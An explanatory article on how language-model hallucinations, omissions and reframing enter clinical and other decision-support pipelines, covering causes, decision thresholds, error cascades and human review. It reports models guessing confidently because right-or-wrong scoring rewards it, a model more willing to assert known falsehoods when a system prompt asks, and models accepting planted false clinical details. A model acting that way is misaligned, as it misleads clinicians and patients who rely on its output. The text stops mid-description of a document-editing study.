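# Hallucination in decision-support systems: how small errors change decisions and affect user trust

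## What a hallucination is and how model output enters a decision

A hallucination is output from a language model that reads as a statement of fact but is false or unsupported by the material the model received. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Hospitals, companies and public bodies now use such text in decision-support systems, which are programs that give information or recommendations to the person making a decision. The text may be a summary of a patient's file, a suggested diagnosis or a list of contracts to cancel.

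An invented case shows how a small error travels. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate, a drug that damps down the immune system and can harm the liver. Her family doctor's record contains this line:

> Methotrexate 10 mg once a week, cut from 15 mg in March after a blood test suggested possible liver irritation.

Her joints are still swollen, so the doctor refers her to a specialist and has a language model draft the referral summary from her record. The draft gives her dose as 15 mg once a week, but she takes 10 mg. The doctor skims it and sends it. The specialist, who does not have the full record, believes she is still in pain on 15 mg and prescribes 20 mg, intending a 5 mg increase. This doubles her actual dose, and her liver may already have reacted to 15 mg.

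### Hallucination, omission and reframing

The wrong dose is a hallucination, but the same line can go wrong in other ways.

| Text in the summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Methotrexate 15 mg once a week. | Hallucination: it contradicts the record. |
| Methotrexate 10 mg once a week, taken with folic acid. | Hallucination: the record does not mention folic acid. |
| Methotrexate 10 mg once a week. | Omission: the cut in March and the reason for it are missing. |
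| Methotrexate continues at 10 mg once a week after a small adjustment from 15 mg in March, when a blood test merely hinted at liver irritation. | Reframing: the facts are intact, but the warning has become a footnote. |

Researchers often call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic", as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does. The folic acid is the more awkward case because doctors commonly prescribe it alongside methotrexate, so the addition is plausible and may even be true of this patient. It still counts as a hallucination because nothing in the record supports it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a similar problem during the development of a nursing handover system in Taiwan, where the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that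 nobody had entered in the record.

Truth about the world and faithfulness to the supplied evidence are different standards. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces a dispute over whether "hallucination" should refer only to output that is unfaithful to the evidence. If the family doctor had mistyped the dose, a summary that copied the error would be faithful to the record but wrong about the patient's dose, and checking the summary against the record would not reveal the mistake.

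An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. The fact must be relevant because every summary leaves something out. For hospital discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* limits omissions to information needed for the patient's safe and effective care. The reason for the March cut would clearly meet that standard.

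Reframing is a change of tone or emphasis that alters what the source conveys without stating a new false fact. Whether a change is reframing or hallucination can depend on words like "possible". One expert reviewer in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) complained that a news summary had lost the article's speculative tone and presented everything as factual. Playing a doubt up or down is reframing, but a summary stating that the blood test *showed* liver damage would be a hallucination, because the record does not support that claim.

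Published work does not use "hallucination" and related terms consistently. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, treat framing as a combination of selective emphasis and omission. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses "hallucination" for seven kinds of medical error, including neglect of the supplied context. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. So two hallucination rates can differ a good deal simply because the researchers counted different things.

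### Why models hallucinate

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text true or false. The model learns patterns that recur in the text, including spelling, grammar and facts that appear often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to a research paper of the same name, compares learning rarer facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. No amount of training helps with that task, because the photograph contains no information about the date.

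The model does learn what an answer looks like. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by the probability the model assigns to each, so that anything above a fixed cut-off counts as valid. Some statements will land on the wrong side. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model trained on error-free text,

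> rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of missorted statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Only the sorting term remains, so where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts badly and must also generate falsehoods.

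For arbitrary facts of this kind, the proof implies that the rate of hallucination after pretraining should be roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate is based on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next one is to be something not seen before. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports from earlier studies that models are more likely to fabricate information about a concept the rarer it is in the training text. It also raises the concern that medicine and law are full of rare terms, and that people consult a model in these fields because they lack the expertise themselves.

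Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of books and articles appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the argument, attributes this to the form of the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models also reproduce errors from their training text. Missing knowledge does not explain the error in the methotrexate summary either, because the right dose was in the text the model received. The inequality does extend to prompts that contain a document, but what it implies there depends on how well the model separates a right summary from a wrong one, which researchers have to measure.

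After pretraining, developers adjust the model's behaviour in post-training, partly to remove such errors. This works up to a point, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how models are scored. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore gives a model a 1-in-365 chance of a point that it could not earn by admitting ignorance. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty.

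Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how far this can go. OpenAI compared two of its own models from 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy than the model it is compared with, but gives nearly three times as many false answers. Penalizing errors would make it better for a model to abstain when it is unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing improves the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Nine of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

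Human raters may also encourage hallucination. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues, however, list training on human feedback among the methods that reduce hallucination. Both can be true, because raters can catch a common misconception but still reward an invented detail they can't check.

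It is trivial to prove that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading. The claim that hallucination persists because developers pursue these scores is about how companies work, and the evidence for it is indirect. Three of the paper's four authors listed OpenAI as their employer in 2025, so they were well placed to know, but their evidence is a survey of tests and an experiment on how scoring favours or disfavours one remedy. They did not follow a model through training under different scoring rules. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the problem, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

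### From source to decision

A decision pipeline is the sequence of steps from source material through model output and human review to a decision. In the methotrexate case, it runs from the record to the draft, the family doctor's skim and the specialist's prescription. Sometimes the source is speech, as with ambient scribes, which capture a consultation and turn it into a summary or a letter (NHS England, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*). NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve the output before any further action.

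Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on what they can compare the output with. The family doctor had the record and knew the patient, but the specialist had only the summary. By the time the dose mattered, the family doctor, the one person who could easily have corrected it, had already approved it, and the approval probably made it look safer. The wording also gives reviewers little help, because a language model's false sentences are usually as fluent as its true ones. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, trace this to training that rewards coherent and plausible text over true text.

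An error in a model's output does harm by changing a decision, so we should compare what the person decided with what they would have decided if they had read the source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, describe this effect for omitted, reframed and invented content. For reframing, they rely on an older finding from psychology that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They assume that this also holds for readers of model-written summaries, which experiments on people would need to test.

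Output enters a decision in one of three roles:

- **It informs.** The referral summary describes the patient and leaves the specialist to draw the conclusion.
- **It recommends.** The system proposes 20 mg, and the specialist accepts or declines.
- **It takes effect automatically.** The system sends the new prescription to the pharmacy, and a person learns of it afterwards if at all.

Decision support by definition requires a person who decides, so only software in the first two roles qualifies. In practice, the roles overlap. A summary that includes the phrase "inadequate response to 15 mg" practically amounts to a recommendation for a higher dose. An official who approves a list of contract cancellations without opening any of the contracts has turned a recommendation into an automatic action, whatever the procedure requires.

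### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will be right, though some papers, such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is what a person does with the output, and researchers measure it by observing whether the person follows it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, because neither measure can substitute for the other. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they do not trust. Saving time and reducing workload also drive reliance (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). The specialist may think little of machine-written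 summaries and use this one anyway because the clinic is running late and the full record is in another system.

Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the output:

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

When output only informs a decision, "following" it means acting as though it were true. Over-reliance describes an outcome and does not imply blame, so the specialist who prescribed based on "15 mg" over-relied on the output even though they were not careless.

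Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. It makes people more likely to accept output whether it is right or wrong, so it goes unnoticed when the output is right and leads to over-reliance when the output is wrong. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, when someone checks carefully but lacks the knowledge or documents to see the error. To reject wrong output and keep the rest, people need a way to tell them apart. Designers can help by providing a confidence cue, which is a mark, number or phrase indicating how likely an output is to be right.

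Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) limits the term to cases where a person who was right at first adopts wrong advice. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice, whom the table above includes. The narrower definition gives better evidence that the advice caused the error, but it requires recording each person's answer before showing the advice. Most real workplaces don't record a first answer, but the broader definition can still be applied there.

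The table also fits omissions less well than errors in a recommendation or a single figure, such as a dose, because readers can't accept or refuse information they never see. For example, a model's output may correctly state "Methotrexate 10 mg once a week" but leave out that the patient had a worrying blood test while taking 15 mg. A specialist who relies on that output may well put her back on 15 mg.

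## Why some small errors change a decision and most do not

The specialist in the methotrexate case acted on one wrong figure, but many false sentences don't change a decision. Whether an error does depends partly on how close the reader already was to choosing differently. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for the point at which a treatment decision changes, which is how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its risks.

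### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and no further test is available. The doctor puts the probability of disease at p. In the derivation that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give in *The threshold model revisited*, B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

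> p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice switches from one option to the other. Suppose needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and needed treatment does 4 units of good. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.20. Real thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

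Now suppose a model's summary invents a risk factor that would double the odds of disease. (The odds are p divided by 1 − p.) Two patients receive the same false sentence:

| True probability | True odds | Odds after the error | Probability after the error | Decision at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.26 | Changes to treatment |
| 0.03 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.06 | Still no treatment |

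With this threshold, an error that doubles the odds changes the decision only for patients whose true probability lies between 0.11 and 0.20. A much smaller error can change the decision for a patient close to the threshold, while a larger one may not change it for a patient far below. Raising the odds by a tenth moves a patient from 0.19 to 0.205, which is over the threshold, but multiplying them by five moves the patient at 0.03 only to 0.13. A hallucination rate measures neither the size of an error nor its effect on the decision.

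The formula also gives the expected loss from a wrong decision. Treating a patient below the threshold loses, on average, (H + B) times the distance between the patient's probability and the threshold, which is 0.25 units for the patient at 0.15 and only 0.05 for the one at 0.19. So an error that shifts the probability slightly can change only close decisions, where the two options are almost equally good. But an error of only a few words, such as dropping "not" from a test result, may shift the probability a great deal.

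Omissions have the opposite effect. If the summary leaves out a real risk factor that doubles the odds, the reader's estimate is half the true odds, and patients with a true probability between 0.20 and 0.33 don't get the treatment they should.

The threshold depends on how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this. If the illustrative patient minds the side effects twice as much, H rises to 2 and B falls to 3, because people who need the treatment suffer the side effects too. The threshold becomes 0.40, and the invented risk factor no longer changes the decision. They acknowledge that calculated thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on, so the formula is better at explaining which errors matter than at predicting what a particular doctor will do.

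In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the idea to cases where a test is available. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, with testing as the best choice between them. An invented risk factor that raises the estimated probability into this range may cause only an unnecessary test, and the result may correct the error. If it raises the estimate above the upper threshold, the doctor treats the patient without the test that might have exposed the mistake.

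Some decisions have no threshold that an error must cross to change the outcome. The specialist wanted to add 5 mg to the current dose, so the 5 mg error in the summary changed the prescription by 5 mg.

### Errors in a chain of steps

A model may extract facts from a file, summarise them, compare the summary with a guideline and draft a letter, and it can make an error at any step. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 82% for 20 steps (0.99²⁰) and 61% for 50 steps (0.99⁵⁰). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces a well-known version of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, who applied it to each word or word fragment a model generates and concluded that long outputs were bound to fail.

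In practice, chains may be shorter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later in the chain corrects them. It also treats every error as a failure. The table changes one assumption at a time, with invented figures and the same average error rate of 1% per step:

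| Illustration | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 82% free of errors | 61% |
| All errors fall in one file in ten, at 10% per step | 91% free of errors | 90% |
| Later steps correct half of all errors | 90% free of remaining errors | 78% |
| Only one error in ten would change the decision | 98% free of errors that matter | 95% |

The second row shows how much it matters whether errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few messy files, most chains are flawless and a few are full of mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors also cluster within a single text, at a few key points, and that models routinely correct themselves midway. A clinic with clustered errors could do better by having a person review the messy files than by checking every file briefly.

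Errors can also breed further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this. If each step fails with probability q when everything before it is right, and c is the strength with which earlier errors raise later ones, the failure probability at step t is about

> q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

The paper does not fit c to data. If the error rate q starts at 1% per step and each error raises it by an invented c of 0.05 (5 percentage points), a 50-step chain contains about 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.5 if errors do not affect later steps. The chance of a chain with no errors is 61% in both cases, because c has no effect until the first error, but the chains that fail contain more errors on average. Tests have found that earlier errors make later ones more likely in some models but not in others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*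 (2025), for example, found no such effect in Qwen3 models with step-by-step "thinking" switched on.

A false fact can do more harm when it is copied. Suppose the specialist's reply quotes the 15 mg dose, the family doctor's system files the reply, and a later summary takes the dose from it. The wrong dose now appears in three documents that seem to confirm one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses "contamination" for an error that a system keeps and reuses, and "cascade" for one error that influences several later events.

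The patient in the earlier example has a 0.15 probability of disease without the risk factor and 0.26 with it. A wary reader might initially give the risk factor a 10% chance of being real and multiply the odds by five for each independent mention. One mention raises that chance to 36%, and three mentions raise it to 93% if the reader takes them as independent. The probability of disease then rises from 0.19, just below the treatment threshold, to 0.25, and the doctor treats. The two extra documents were copies and contained no new evidence. Correcting the original would not help unless someone also found the copies.

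### Human review as a filter

A person who checks the output can stop an error before it reaches the decision. If the reviewer misses some share of the errors, then

> errors that get through = error rate × share missed

If a model makes an error in 10% of its drafts and a reviewer misses half of them, errors get through in 5% of drafts. Suppose a better model lowers the error rate to 7%, but the reviewer, who now sees fewer mistakes, relaxes and misses 80% of them. Errors then get through in 5.6% of drafts, which is worse than before. The better model improves the result only if the reviewer misses less than about 71% of its errors.

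A sensible reviewer might well relax that far. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still hidden falls as the reviewer keeps looking, but by less with each extra minute. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from a missed error will check less as the AI model improves. In Lijo's model, the reduced checking exactly cancels the reduction in errors. Our reviewer would spend less time checking and miss 71% of errors instead of 50%, so 5.0% of drafts would still contain an error.

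This continues until errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's illustrative figures are five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and ten hours to deal with one that slips through. With these figures, the threshold is an error in about 0.85% of drafts. Below that rate, the reviewer stops checking, and further improvements in the model do reduce the errors that get through.

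The result gets worse only if the reviewer trusts the model too much, but a little too much is enough. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes that the new model errs in 6.25% of drafts, when the true rate is 7%, will miss 80% of the errors. Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

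Dell'Acqua concludes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better tool can lead to worse decisions even when the person using it knows exactly how good it is. In the paper's model, people who make an effort always get the right answer, but they dislike effort and make it only when the tool leaves them in enough doubt. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless tool, because the person does all the work, and with a perfect tool, but any tool in between leads to some mistakes. Much of this follows from assuming that an attentive person is never wrong. Dell'Acqua expects the tension between tool quality and human effort to remain in a more realistic model, but does not develop one.

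To find out whether better models lead to worse results in practice, researchers would have to count errors before and after review, on the same kind of task, at two or more error rates. Lijo proposes blind audits of finished work, with and without the tool. Researchers would also need to know what the reviewers believed about the error rate and what consequences they would face for missing an error, in order to tell over-trust from a reasonable decision to check less.

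Such studies are expensive when errors are rare, because at an error rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 drafts to observe 100 errors. Planting errors in the drafts is cheaper, but it raises the error rate that reviewers encounter, which may make them more alert.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this problem in a flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people operated the simulator for four half-hour sessions while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it alternated between low and high. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently at any level of reliability.

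That suggests steady performance and competing work are the causes, and a doctor who reads summaries between patients may face both. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) found in two similar experiments that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. With highly reliable systems, people monitored less well as they gained experience.

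The largest body of evidence on rarity comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts.

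The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Reviewers of model output rarely get such prompt feedback, so their shift may be smaller. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean journals published striking results more readily. Still, the problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study of seven remedies in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

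People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but more errors get through with a more accurate model only if the share missed rises faster than the error rate falls. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. But targets became fifty times rarer, so the number missed per bag still fell by more than 90%. As a crude extrapolation, if the same proportional relationship held between error rates of 10% and 7%, our reviewer would go from missing 50% of errors to missing about 57%. Errors would then get through in 4.0% of drafts, down from 5.0%.

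*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. Some of the aid's miscalculations were "inconsequential" because it still recommended the right vehicle. When the display showed how the aid had reached its scores, people failed to reject 24% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 35% from the more reliable one. Reliability made no clear difference with a less detailed display, or when the results for both displays were combined. Even if the rise from 24% to 35% is real, it is an increase of about half, while the share of faulty trials fell from 35% to 10%. The more reliable aid therefore still led to fewer wrong choices, unless the mix of harmless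 and consequential errors differed greatly between the aids.

Dell'Acqua's own experiment is the most direct test of the reversal. Professional recruiters each received a tool that was 85% accurate, a tool that was 75% accurate or no tool, and those with a tool were told its accuracy. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without one, who averaged 20 seconds. The weaker tool raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the better tool by 2.1, but the difference between the tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the weaker tool's advantage was of borderline statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

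Recruiters who used the better tool were right about 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Their main problem was rejecting good advice, so "falling asleep" is an odd description of what happened.

None of these tasks involved finding a mistake in a model's fluent output. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained hidden defects, which the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and for 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were defective, so rarity cannot explain why people missed the defects. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible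 failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

The size of an error also affects whether reviewers catch it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read an agent's step-by-step log missed small errors with large effects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. At those rates, experts would miss 71% of two-point errors and 45% of four-point errors. If both were equally common, a missed four-point error would have to be more than about 1.6 times as likely to change a decision as a missed two-point error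 for four-point errors to change more decisions overall.

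## How errors start and spread in tests of models without human users

Researchers who want to know where errors come from often test models without human users. They give a model a fixed set of inputs and score its output, sometimes using a second model to do the scoring. This makes it easy to run thousands of cases, or to change one word of a case and see how the answer changes.

### Error rates in late 2026

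Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer factual questions from memory. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, gives the hallucination rates of four current models. The last column below is an illustration that assumes each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
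|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in 2025, it defined the rate as

> wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The second number includes the questions that the model declined to answer. On the SimpleQA results given earlier, o4-mini would score 99% by this measure (75 out of 76) and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33% (26 out of 78). The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 50%. If the older model knew 50 answers in 100 and the newer one 60, wrong answers would have fallen from 25 to 24. But better knowledge could hardly close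 the gap with Google's models, because Astra would have to answer about 95% of the questions correctly to give as few wrong answers as Hydrogen does in the table.

The same trade-off between guessing and declining appears in Anthropic's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without looking anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more cautious on a multilingual test of facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model), reports that it answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and "unsure" 55.2% of the time. Artificial Analysis's formula would give a hallucination rate of about 18%, but the questions were different, so this rate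 can't be used to rank the model against the four in the table.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The test measures how often a new model makes any error in its response and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little reasoning time. OpenAI warns that the results don't represent error rates in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which users had already flagged errors.

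Published descriptions of such tests are incomplete. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. The scores in OpenAI's launch announcement are each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so a clinic that runs the model on a cheaper setting might not get the same performance.

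Models also make occasional mistakes on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the same five averaged 86%. The drop is about what chance would produce over five tries, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all five right 86% of the time. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

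An organisation that tests a system by asking each question once will therefore see a result close to the 97%. In daily use, the same question comes up many times in slightly different words, and some patients will get the wrong answer.

### False details in the question

A model can also pick up an error from its input. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. The researchers gave the cases to six models, including GPT-4o, and counted a failure whenever a model accepted or elaborated on the invented detail.

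That happened in about half to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' choice of words less random did not significantly improve the results.

A model that only repeats the invented disease is faithful to its source, like the summary that copies a mistyped dose. If the model also explains how doctors treat the disease, it adds its own claims, which are hallucinations by either standard. The added explanation is probably more dangerous, because a reader who might question an unfamiliar name on its own is less likely to do so when fluent medical text surrounds it.

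All the models in that test are now old. The same group tested 20 models with more than three million prompts in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation across clinical notes and social media* (2026). The models accepted false medical claims in 32% of the plainly worded prompts. The rate was 46% when the researchers inserted a false element into a real hospital discharge note, but 9% for health myths from social media.

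Omar and colleagues also rewrote the claims to include several kinds of bad argument. Saying that everyone believes a claim cut acceptance to 12%, possibly because models have learned to associate that phrasing with misinformation. Attributing the claim to an authority raised acceptance slightly, to 35%. This is a concern for decision support, where the input is mostly clinical prose written by people with authority. A false sentence in a discharge note has none of the features that seem to make models less likely to accept a claim.

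Patients supply false premises too, usually without knowing it. For example, a patient who wrongly thinks surgery is impossible might ask how to manage the side effects of chemotherapy, when surgery would be the better treatment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 585 such questions about cancer in *Cancer-Myth*. None of the leading models they first tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the false assumption more than 30% of the time. The researchers had looked for questions that models handle badly, so the rate should be higher for ordinary patients' questions.

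Newer models do seem to push back more. On a general test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, as *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports. That still leaves one false premise in five, and progress has not been steady. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked for it and the harm seemed low. (A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an organisation gives a model before any user types a question.)

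GPT-6.2 scored 53.3% on a mental health benchmark, down from 58.7%. 极客公园 attributes the drop to a tendency to answer immediately without asking for more context. If a referral lacked a fact, a model with this tendency would guess it instead of asking.

### Changes of wording that should not matter

Accurate input can still lead a model to make errors. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. They added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language, and swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

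After the changes, the models recommended that patients manage at home 7% to 9% more often. Colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made more errors for women, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of gender.

An irrelevant change of style seems to act as weak evidence that the patient is less ill. It would alter the advice only in decisions close to the treatment threshold, where a mistake often does the least harm. But the errors were mostly towards less care, and they would repeatedly affect the same people, such as patients who are frightened or write in a second language, a pattern that an average error rate would not show.

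GPT-4 is several generations old, but *Humanity's First Exam* is evidence that the best models of late 2026 still make errors on close variants of a question. Its questions are not medical, however, and do not measure the direction of the errors.

### Errors that grow over several steps

How errors add up over a long chain of steps depends on whether one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a very simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. At every turn, it receives some words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in execution.

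Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model was not penalized for starting from a wrong total. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, so seeing its own mistakes made the model more likely to make another. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that used step-by-step "thinking" did not, and thinking also lengthened the runs that models could complete. GPT-5 with thinking completed more than 1,000 steps in a single response, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

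In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on document editing, which is closer to office work than adding numbers is. They had 19 models carry out long series of edits on documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code and musical notation. The edits came in pairs, with the second undoing the first, so a model that made no errors would end with the original document. The researchers measured the damage by comparing the final document with the original.

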